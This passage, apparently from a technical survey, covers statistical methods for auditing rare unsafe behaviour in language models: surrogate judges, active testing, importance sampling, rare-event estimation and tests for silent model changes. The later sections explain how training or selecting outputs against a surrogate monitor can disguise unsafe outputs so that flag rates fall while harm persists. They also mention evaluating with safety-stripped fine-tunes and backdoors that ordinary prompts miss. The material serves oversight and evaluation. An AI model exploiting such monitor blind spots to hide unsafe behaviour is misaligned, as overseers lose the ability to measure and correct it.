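where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate's verdicts and the judge's. The largest possible saving, as a share of the audits, is therefore ρ². The tuned estimator approaches this limit as the number of surrogate readings grows. In the example ρ² is 0.51 for the first surrogate, so it can at best halve the number of audits, and 0.16 for the second.

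When the behaviour is rare, ρ² is roughly the share of unsafe outputs that the surrogate flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. For the first surrogate this gives 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.52, close to the exact value. To save 90% of the audits, a surrogate would have to flag about 95% of unsafe outputs, and about 95% of its flags would have to be correct.

The paper's best-known result concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If the judge agrees with the ground truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good output, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels. In the example, the target gives a safe output 98% of the time. The second surrogate agrees with the trusted judge on 97.0% of outputs, so the limit applies to it. The first agrees on 98.9%, so the limit doesn't apply, and its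 largest possible saving is slightly more than half.

High agreement with the judge does not guarantee any saving. A surrogate that never flags anything would agree with the judge on 98% of these outputs but be useless. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving can be zero at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%, even if the judge is unbiased. A surrogate with high agreement can also have a large bias relative to the rate of a rare behaviour. With 98.9% agreement, the surrogate's estimate alone could be wrong by up to 1.1 percentage points, more than half the true rate.

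In experiments, language models judged other models' answers to the MMLU exam questions, and GPT-4 compared chatbot replies in MT-Bench. The best possible reduction in the number of ground-truth labels needed stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes/no verdict consistently increased the reduction. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this raised it slightly above a factor of two for a somewhat weaker model, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. The models are from 2024, but the limit depends only on the correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels, so it applies equally to newer models. A larger reduction is possible when judging an output is much easier than producing a good one, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

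A surrogate that reads only the prompt cannot predict which output the target will sample, and this limits how many audits it can save. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts with refusal probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50, a perfect copy of the target's probabilities explains 0.060 of the total variance of 0.190. If each audit is one run of the target, even this surrogate can save only 32% of the audits. If every prompt had the same refusal probability, it would save none. An operator who can read the target's event probability can avoid this limit by using that probability as y instead of a single sampled outcome.

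### Choosing which outputs to audit

The limit assumes that every output is equally likely to be audited, so choosing cases more carefully can overcome it. In the example, a random audit of 2,000 outputs includes only about 38 that the surrogate flagged. The operator could instead draw 195 at random from the flagged outputs and 1,805 from the rest, estimate the share of unsafe outputs in each group, and combine the two shares according to the groups' sizes in traffic:

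0.0189 × 0.741 + 0.9811 × 0.0061 = 0.020.

This division gives the smallest margin, 0.37 points, compared with 0.43 for the tuned estimator on a random audit. With it, about 730 audits would match the precision of 2,000 random audits without a surrogate. Most audits still go to unflagged outputs because 30% of unsafe outputs are unflagged. An operator who checked only the flagged outputs would find unsafe outputs making up 1.40% of all outputs and miss another 0.60%.

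Evaluators can also choose prompts adaptively without a surrogate. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over the model's chance of refusing each prompt in a fixed test set, and update it after every run. If the distribution starts out uniform, three refusals in ten runs give it a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13. They use these distributions to decide which prompt to run next and to estimate, for example, how many prompts have a refusal probability above some threshold.

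Active testing uses a surrogate model to set each input's probability of being labelled. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for language models. It uses few labels to estimate a target model's average loss, where the loss on each input is −log of the probability the target gives to the correct label. The surrogate predicts the correct label, so it approximates the human labeller, not the target. It is a language model prompted with a few labelled examples, 50 for most tasks, and it isn't trained further as new labels arrive.

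The method chooses each input with probability proportional to the target's expected loss on it, calculated using the surrogate's label probabilities. This expected loss is the cross-entropy H(π, p), where π is the surrogate's distribution over labels and p is the target's. If both give "positive" a probability of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.33 nats. If the surrogate gives it 0.9 and the target 0.1, the expected loss is 2.08 nats, so that input is more than six times as likely to be chosen. The method therefore favours inputs where the two distributions differ or the surrogate's probability is spread across labels.

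A plain average over these inputs would overstate the target's loss. The estimator that Berrada and colleagues use, called LURE, weights each loss by roughly

(1/N)/(probability of choosing the input),

with a small adjustment because no input is chosen twice. An input that was twice as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts about half. No input's chance falls below a tenth of its chance under random sampling, which keeps the estimate unbiased. A poor surrogate then makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

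An alternative to LURE uses only the surrogate, averaging its expected losses over all inputs. Because the surrogate is fixed, collecting more labels does not change this average. In tests, this estimator did well for one target on a hate-speech dataset but was otherwise much less accurate than LURE.

Across four text-classification tasks, with several versions of Llama 2 as the target and up to 400 labels, LURE had a median squared error 32% lower than random sampling. Because the squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to its size, this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels for the same error. Berrada and colleagues also stress that a 7-billion-parameter surrogate can guide the testing of a 70-billion-parameter target. Their detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the squared error after 100 labels, in units of 0.0001, for the more accurate version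 of the 70-billion-parameter target, which had labelled examples in its prompt.

| Task | Random sampling | Llama 2 7B as surrogate | Gemma 3 4B as surrogate | Llama 2 70B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 16.9 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Subjective or objective | 6.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Hate speech | 11.9 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
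| MMLU exam questions | 41.9 | 51.3 | 34.8 | 45.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter surrogate beat random sampling on only two of the five tasks. On the subjectivity task, its expected losses had almost no correlation with the target's actual losses, so the choice of inputs was close to random. With a less accurate version of the target, which had no examples in its prompt, the surrogate beat random sampling on every task except MMLU. The even smaller Gemma model was more dependable. The researchers report that choosing inputs by the 7-billion-parameter surrogate's own entropy also worked well, and this method avoids running the target on inputs that nobody will label.

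The worst result in the table is for film reviews with Llama 2 70B as the surrogate. The target is the same model with the same examples, so the surrogate can't predict its confident mistakes. The method rarely chooses inputs on which the model is confident, and gives them a large weight when it does. In this dataset many such inputs had wrong labels, which made correct answers look like serious errors. Of the 45 inputs on which the target's loss exceeded 5 nats, 75% were mislabelled. Removing these reduced the problem, and removing all 136 inputs with a loss above 3 nats, of which 67% were mislabelled, eliminated it. An operator auditing this way should therefore have someone recheck verdicts with both a large weight and a large loss. Discarding every surprising case would also remove the target's real mistakes.

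An operator normally runs active testing only once, so Berrada and colleagues also provide a way to estimate its error from a single run. They draw 1,000 random resamples of the weighted losses and measure how much the average varies between them. They then put an approximate 95% interval around this estimate of the squared error. To check the interval, they obtained the true squared error by repeating the whole procedure 100 times. The interval contained the true value in 88% of cases overall, and in about 94% for most runs once there were at least 100 labels. These percentages are coverage rates for the squared error, not for the target's average loss. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each choice of input depends on the earlier ones and the resampling ignores this.

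## Estimating rare behaviours

If a target misbehaves on a prompt with probability 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers contains an example only 5% of the time. Otherwise the estimate is zero, and a single example gives an estimate of 1 in 500, which is twenty times too high. For an event of probability P and n samples, the standard error relative to P is about 1/√(nP). Reducing it to 10% takes 100/P samples, or a million answers to this prompt. A surrogate can be very close to the target overall and still be wrong about a rare event by a factor of ten, so its estimate can't replace sampling.

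### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the difference. If the proposal is q, the correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q:

P(event | x) = Σ_y p(y|x) h(x, y) = Σ_y q(y|x) [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] h(x, y).

The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from q. The operator therefore draws n outputs from q and computes

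estimate = (1/n) Σ_i w_i h(x, y_i), with w_i = p(y_i|x)/q(y_i|x).

An output that shows the behaviour counts as its importance weight w_i, and any other output counts as zero. For example, the target might give unsafe advice with probability 0.0001 and the proposal with probability 0.2. If every unsafe reply is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal, each has a weight of 0.0005. A sample of 500 replies from the proposal contains about 100 unsafe ones, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million replies for the same precision.

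The formula is valid only if the proposal can produce all of the target's possible outputs that show the behaviour. Angell and colleagues state this support condition for all of the target's outputs. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, require it only for outputs that show the behaviour, because other outputs add zero to the estimate. If the proposal can't produce some of the required outputs, the estimate converges to the probability of the rest, which is too low. Many text generators discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probability to zero, so the operator should switch this off for the proposal.

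Importance sampling requires both models' probabilities for the same text, so the operator needs the target's weights or echo access. The operator must also compute the target's probabilities at the live service's temperature. Only the outputs that show the behaviour need scoring, so in the example the target scores about 100 replies and generates none.

A surrogate that closely matches the target is a poor proposal distribution for importance sampling because it produces the behaviour about as rarely as the target does. If the surrogate's distribution q equals the target's distribution p, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to direct sampling, though from a smaller model. The ideal proposal is p restricted to outputs that show the behaviour. Every weight would then equal P, the behaviour's probability under the target, and a single sample would give the exact answer, but sampling from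 that distribution is as hard as the original problem. A practical proposal has to make the behaviour common while keeping the relative frequencies of the different unsafe replies close to the target's.

### A test on five language models

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. Each proposal was a version of the target model made more likely to show the behaviour. They selected it using a tenth of the 313 harmful requests, then applied it to all of them. For each request, they drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 drawn from the target.

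The weighted estimates generally agreed with this reference and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But the reference is unreliable at probabilities this low. A behaviour with probability 0.0001 is absent from 37% of sets of 10,000 answers. The comparison excludes requests whose reference value is zero, so the remaining requests with this true probability have an average reference value of about 0.00016. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some weighted estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, and there are too few reference samples to confirm them.

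A second test used harmless but leading prompts, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (inventing facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

An estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For Phi-4, the most harmful rewording of one request raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the same request raised the estimate from zero to 0.14.

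They then used the estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share F of prompts have an event probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts has a probability above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and n = 1,000, the chance is 63%. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted this chance well for the other 70%. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably fell into both parts, which makes this an easier test than predicting for new traffic.

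### What a small surrogate would lose

The proposal models in these experiments were as large as their targets, so they saved compute only by reducing the number of samples needed. A small surrogate would use less compute per sample, but its importance weights would vary more, so it might need many more samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs on the order of exp(KL(p||q)) samples under conditions that often hold in practice. A forward KL of 5 nats requires about 150 samples, and 10 nats about 22,000. An estimate of a rare event's probability must be accurate relative to that small probability, so the relevant divergence is KL(p_E||q), where p_E is the target distribution p restricted to outputs that show the behaviour.

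Beh and colleagues show that this divergence has two parts:

KL(p_E||q) = log(1/Q) + KL(p_E||q_E).

Q is the probability that the surrogate shows the behaviour, and q_E is the surrogate's distribution restricted to outputs that show it. The number of samples needed is therefore of order (1/Q) × exp(KL(p_E||q_E)). In direct sampling, the KL divergence is zero and Q equals P, so an event of probability 0.0001 needs of order 10,000 samples. The table gives the sample counts for a surrogate that shows the behaviour with probability 0.2.

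| KL between the two models' unsafe replies | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 5 |
| 5 nats | 740 |
| 7.6 nats | 10,000 |
| 10 nats | 110,000 |

If the KL divergence is above 7.6 nats, this surrogate needs more samples than direct sampling, even though it produces unsafe replies 2,000 times as often. These sample counts are roughly where an estimate begins to settle, and precise estimates need more. The threshold is also less sharp when the logarithms of the weights vary a lot. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, 100 tosses of a fair coin stand in for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 samples. But the log-weights have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the range within one standard deviation runs from about 80 to 180,000 samples.

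A surrogate a twentieth of the target's size can generate about twenty times as many replies with the same computation. This compensates for about 3 extra nats of divergence, since exp(3) is about 20, or 0.01 nats per token in a 300-token reply. Harmless differences in wording count fully towards the divergence, because each weight compares the two models' probabilities for one exact text. A surrogate can therefore match the target's distribution over meanings and still be useless as a proposal for long replies. If the two models' unsafe replies differ by 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token reply accumulates 30 nats, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about 10¹³. At the same rate, a 20-token tool call accumulates 2 nats and needs only about seven times as many samples, so small surrogates are much more promising for short outputs.

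The surrogate must also show the behaviour at least about as often as the target. Beh and colleagues prove that if Q is negligible compared with P, importance sampling can fail at sample sizes where direct sampling succeeds. Q is likely to be this small if the surrogate's training data left out unusual answers. They also caution that when both methods converge, direct sampling may sometimes converge faster.

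An operator who can run the target for some of the samples can guard against a poor surrogate by drawing a share a of the replies from the target and the rest from the surrogate. The weight becomes p/(a p + (1 − a) q), which cannot exceed 1/a. If a tenth of the replies come from the target, the operator needs at most ten times as many samples as direct sampling, however bad the surrogate is. A good surrogate still provides nearly all of its original reduction in samples.

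### Checking the weights

The operator can't calculate KL(p_E||q) in advance, because that would take many examples of the target's rare behaviour, so the checks have to rely on the weights. The standard error is a poor guide, because a sample that contains none of the rare, very large weights gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any two distributions and any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably fall below the tolerance. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but in the coin example the estimated error also stayed misleadingly small in samples of up to a million.

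One proposed test of whether the sample size is large enough takes the largest weight as a share of the total, averages this share over repeated runs, and accepts the sample size if the average is below a limit such as 1%. A related measure in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) divides the number of samples by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. If one of 1,000 samples carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size by this measure is 63.

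The Pareto k diagnostic examines the whole upper tail of the weights. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the M largest of S weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, or about 95 weights when S is 1,000. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these. Under this distribution, the share of tail weights that exceed the tail's starting point by more than z is

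(1 + kz/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and k the shape. A larger k means a heavier tail. If k is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the estimate settles at the usual rate. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate is still useful after smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with the values expected under the fitted curve, capped at the largest observed weight. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues found convergence impractically slow and the error estimates unreliable.

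They also recommend computing k for the quantity being estimated. When h can be zero, they fit k to √(1 + h²) × w. For a yes/no event, this is at most 1.41 times the plain weight, so the resulting k mostly describes the weights of all outputs. The estimate above uses only the outputs that show the behaviour, so the operator should also fit k to the weights of those outputs alone.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) uses k to judge variational approximations. In a regression with 100 coefficients, k was 0.61 when the fit ran to a strict tolerance, but 4.4 when it stopped at the software's default. These approximations minimise reverse KL, which tends to make q too narrow and the largest weights very large. A surrogate fitted with reverse KL is likely to have the same problem.

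None of these checks can detect a form of the behaviour that the surrogate never produces. For example, a target might give unsafe advice with probability 0.0001, stating it directly in 60% of cases and putting it in a fictional story in the other 40%. If the surrogate writes only the direct kind and matches the target's wording, all the unsafe replies have the same weight. The standard error is small, no weight dominates and k indicates no problem, but the estimate converges to 0.00006 instead of 0.0001. Giving the stories a probability of 10⁻¹² would satisfy the support condition and make the estimate unbiased, but in practice the estimate would stay near 0.00006, because the missing 0.00004 would come from a reply that appears once in a trillion samples, with a weight of 40 million.

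Yao and colleagues describe the same failure with a target made of two separate bell curves holding 80% and 20% of the probability. An approximation that covers only one of them has constant weights, so k is zero. They suggest starting the fit from several widely spread points to find missing parts. An operator can similarly compare estimates from several surrogates. The operator can also have both models score any known examples of the target's misbehaviour, such as those in incident reports. An example with a far larger weight than any in the sample belongs to a form of misbehaviour that the surrogate has missed.

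Importance sampling is better at showing that a behaviour occurs than at ruling it out. The estimate is never negative, and its expected value is at most the true probability, even when the support condition fails. By Markov's inequality, the estimate therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding twenty times the true probability. A single planned estimate of 0.0001 thus gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 0.000005. An upper bound requires either further assumptions or samples from the target itself. If 10,000 such samples contained no example of the behaviour, the operator could conclude with the same confidence that its probability is below about 0.0003.

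### When the surrogate supplies the prompts

In importance sampling, the choice of surrogate affects how hard the target's event probability is to estimate, but not the probability itself. When the surrogate determines the prompts, the choice can change the probability too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called RareTrap. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the geometry of the surrogate's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its vocabulary. The surrogate is not fitted to the target, and the target only has to return text.

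Eshra and colleagues measured how often such prompts made a target write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost completely. The open models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. RareTrap estimates the small probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets a threshold that the most severe tenth of the answers reach. It then randomly changes the prompts behind those answers, keeps the changes whose answers still reach the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold.

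With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the surrogate for Qwen3.8-27B, three rounds of this produced a set of prompts, 87.8% of which caused near-total repetition. The estimate, from 3,700 answers, was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.878 = 0.00088. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, it was 0.0496, 56 times as high.

Both numbers may be accurate, because they refer to different prompts. Each depends on the target, the surrogate, the chosen prompt length and the random map from numbers to prompts. A given surrogate also does not give consistently high or low estimates. For the same target, the estimated probability of a very long answer was 0.072 with Qwen3-0.6B and 0.086 with Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, switching from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5-0.5B multiplied the estimate for very long answers by five and divided the estimate for repetition by nine.

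Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Holding the surrogate fixed gives every target prompts from the same distribution, so comparisons between targets are meaningful. In the two-surrogate tests, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning repeated itself 1.2 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B under one surrogate and 7 times as often under the other. An operator could therefore report which model repeats itself more often with more confidence than the size of the difference.

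The method also worked on two closed models, though only for very long answers. The estimates were 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at their highest tested reasoning settings. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the Claude estimate applies to the model and filter together. In four settings with open models, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate at probabilities far below the range of these checks.

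### Rare inputs

RareTrap belongs to a line of work on events that are rare because few inputs trigger them. Wu and Hilton introduced the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They specify a distribution of inputs and ask how often a given token is the model's most probable next token, so the only randomness is in the inputs. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and let the output vary.

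| Work | Prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | fixed | random |
| Wu and Hilton | random, from a specified distribution | most probable token |
| Eshra and colleagues, open models | random, defined by a surrogate | most probable token at every step |

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method on small transformer models. One searches for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour and applies importance weights to them. The other records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them. The search methods had lower errors when averaged over eight input distributions, and which search method did better depended on the distribution.

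Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, are less favourable about the search methods, which often found no triggering input and returned zero for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an operator would not have. The main activation method avoids zeros by splitting each activation into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs. Because it treats the parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

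Parulekar and Liu's alternative raises a threshold in stages, as RareTrap does, but moves through the model's activations instead of its prompts. It samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so any mismatch with the real distribution affects the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the older activation method in models with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An operator deciding whether a model is safe to release may want this kind of penalty, while an operator whose staff must investigate every warning may prefer to weight the two errors more evenly.

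In a live service, both prompts and outputs vary, and importance sampling over outputs does not help find rare prompts. If a target misbehaves half the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.00005. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one, however precisely the operator estimates the event probability for each prompt. A surrogate that takes prompts as input can improve this chance by guiding which prompts are sampled, as in active testing. But a dangerous prompt that the surrogate rates as safe will still rarely enter the sample.

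## Keeping the surrogate valid in use

An audit compares the surrogate with one version of the target on one set of prompts, but the operator keeps using the surrogate for weeks or months. The comparison stays valid only if the target and its sampling settings stay the same, the prompts keep coming from the same distribution, the audited cases are a random sample, and nobody uses the surrogate's score to select outputs or train the target.

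Providers can change a model without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. At their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. A surrogate that reads only the prompt gives the same readings before and after such a change. If the new version refuses more often, for example, the surrogate will understate refusals. The operator can detect such errors only by running the target. Changing the live service's temperature can cause the same problem.

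When the mix of prompts changes, the surrogate's estimate is biased towards the old mix. The earlier surrogate that cannot tell two prompts apart gives an estimate that is too low if the prompt with more refusals becomes more common, and too high if it becomes rarer. The distribution of its readings doesn't show the change, because both prompts have the same reading. The operator can look for changes in the length, language or topic of prompts, but needs an audit to tell whether they affect the estimate. A lower AUROC is ambiguous because a different mix of cases can by itself change such ranking measures, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes.

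Audits stop being random when staff review whatever is convenient, such as flagged outputs or user complaints. Flagged outputs usually contain more events than the rest, so they overstate the overall rate. They also exclude every event the surrogate missed, which makes its catch rate look perfect. An audit can also understate the rate, for example if the judge times out on long outputs and most events occur in those. One check is to compare the surrogate's readings in the audit with those in live traffic. If the surrogate flags 1.89% of traffic, a random audit of 2,000 outputs should contain about 38 flagged ones, give or take 12, so an audit with 100 is almost certainly not random.

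### When outputs or training depend on the score

Selecting outputs by the surrogate's score makes low scores more common, even if the behaviour declines by less. Suppose again that 2% of outputs contain unsafe advice, and that the surrogate flags 70% of these and 0.5% of the others. The service now blocks every flagged output and regenerates it until the surrogate doesn't flag the result. The unsafe share of the outputs users receive falls by more than two thirds, to 0.60/98.11, or 0.61%, but their flag rate falls to zero.

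Training against the score can do more damage. It can lower the score by making unsafe advice rarer, or by changing its form so that the surrogate doesn't recognise it. In the worst case, 2% of outputs are still unsafe and the surrogate flags none of them. Its flag rate falls from 1.89% to 0.49%, and every remaining flag is a false alarm. As Zhou and Tao (2026) argue in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, a very low score on a monitor used in training does not show that the behaviour is under control.

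Weaker forms of selection have the same effect. Engineers may choose between model versions by their flag rates, users may reword a request until it passes, or a service may write ten drafts and deliver the one with the lowest score. If all ten drafts are equally likely to be unsafe, their scores differ only because of the surrogate's errors, and the service delivers the draft whose risk the surrogate underestimates most.

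In all these cases, the surrogate tends to understate the behaviour. A falling flag rate is a sign of this if a trusted judge still finds as many events as before in random audits. The judge has to read outputs produced after the selection or training, and its verdicts must not have influenced either. Refitting the surrogate on the new outputs can restore its catch rate, but training against the refitted surrogate may cause the same failure again.

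### Auditing unflagged outputs

A low flag rate is reassuring only if someone has checked the outputs that the surrogate did not flag. Suppose it flags 20,000 of a million outputs, and a judge reads 3,000 of the other 980,000, chosen at random, without finding an event. If a share p of the unflagged outputs contained the event, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^3000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit. The 980,000 unflagged outputs could therefore still contain about 980 events. If the flagged outputs contain 600 real events, the surrogate may have caught anywhere from 38% of all events (600 of 1,580) to 100%.

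The limit is inversely proportional to the size of the audit, so lowering it to 98 events would take about 30,000 clean cases. Finding one event among the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 1,550. The calculation assumes that the judge never misses an event. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit after a clean audit of 3,000 cases is about 1,225.

Concentrating the audit on suspicious cases makes it more likely to find an event but can weaken the upper limit on missed events. Suppose 80,000 unflagged outputs have readings just below the threshold, another 900,000 have lower readings, and the judge reads 1,500 from each group. If it finds nothing, the limit is about 1,800 events, because all of them could be in the larger group, where the judge has read only one output in 600. After training against the score, disguised events are also likely to be in this group.

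An operator who repeats the audit every week can pool the results. Ten clean weeks give 30,000 cases and an upper limit of about 0.01% on the average rate over that period. But once the target changes, the earlier weeks provide no limit for the new version.

### Detecting a changed target

An operator can often detect a change in the target with a one-letter prompt. In the log-probability tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues, the operator sends the letter "x" ten times, requests a single token each time, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The operator repeats this later. Since log-probabilities vary between identical requests, the method averages them for each token within each set of ten, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. It also shuffles the 20 responses between the sets many times, recalculating the difference each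 time. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the target has probably changed.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The method separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the removal of about a thousandth of the weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing hourly would cost $0.14 a year. Repeating 100 algebra exam questions gave an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

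The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They could not verify these changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

If an interface returns only text, the operator can check the target with prompts whose two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the target sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to its weights can break the tie. B3IT, the later method of Chauvin and colleagues, finds such prompts by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one output. It then collects 50 reference outputs for each of five prompts, and every later check collects three new outputs for each, 15 requests in all. If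 the target has not changed, an evenly tied prompt has about a one in four chance of producing the same token three times, but the chance that all five do so is only about 0.1%.

B3IT detected a single fine-tuning step with an AUROC of 0.87. It needs tied prompts, which the researchers found for only 73 to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed persistently. A provider's public changelog corroborated one of these changes, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began going to a 14-billion-parameter model.

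An alarm from either method is a reason to test the surrogate before refitting it, since one step of fine-tuning may have no measurable effect on the event the operator cares about. The absence of an alarm isn't conclusive either, because both methods use only the start of a reply and could miss, for example, a change that affects only the length of replies.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

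An operator who tests for a change every day will eventually get a false alarm. A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chance rises more slowly when tests reuse earlier data, because those tests are not independent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a standard test on a rolling window after every new observation, which he describes as common industry practice. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

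Sequential tests avoid this by treating each observation as a bet. The operator starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it on the surrogate being wrong. Suppose the surrogate gives an event probability of 0.01 and the operator wants to know if the true probability has risen to 0.03. After each audited case, the wealth is multiplied by

0.03/0.01 = 3 if the event occurs, and 0.97/0.99 = 0.98 if it does not.

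If the surrogate is right, the average factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole test. If the true probability is 0.03 from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 260 audits on average. When readings differ between prompts, the operator replaces 0.01 with each prompt's own reading and 0.03 with a correspondingly higher probability.

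The wealth shrinks while the surrogate is right, so later changes take longer to detect. After 1,000 audits without a change, the wealth is typically about 0.0001, and detecting a rise to 0.03 then takes about 950 more audits instead of 260. The operator can restart the test every week, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,040 keeps the total chance of a false alarm over 52 weekly tests at 5% or less. Detecting a rise that is present from the start of the week then takes about 560 audits.

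*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting method to changes in behaviour. The test gives each prompt to both the old and the new version of a model and scores the answers, for example for toxicity from 0 to 1. A small neural network trained on earlier prompts sets the bet for the next ones. Because the test needs answers from both versions, an operator who may lose access to the old one should store its answers in advance.

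To evaluate their test for changes in model behavior, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to remove its safety training. This produced altered versions whose toxicity scores differed from the original's by about 0.001 to 0.045 in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to match another. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. With only 100 samples, it detected a large difference in translation quality in nearly all runs. False alarms stayed below 5% when the model had not changed. The operator can set a tolerance so that small differences do not count. Richter and colleagues caution that the test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts do not trigger.

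When the surrogate stands in for a judge, an alarm may also mean that the judge used in the audits has changed. Li separated the two cases with a fixed set of 200 outputs that people had already scored. The current judge rescored one of these for every five new outputs. Because these 200 outputs and their human scores never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

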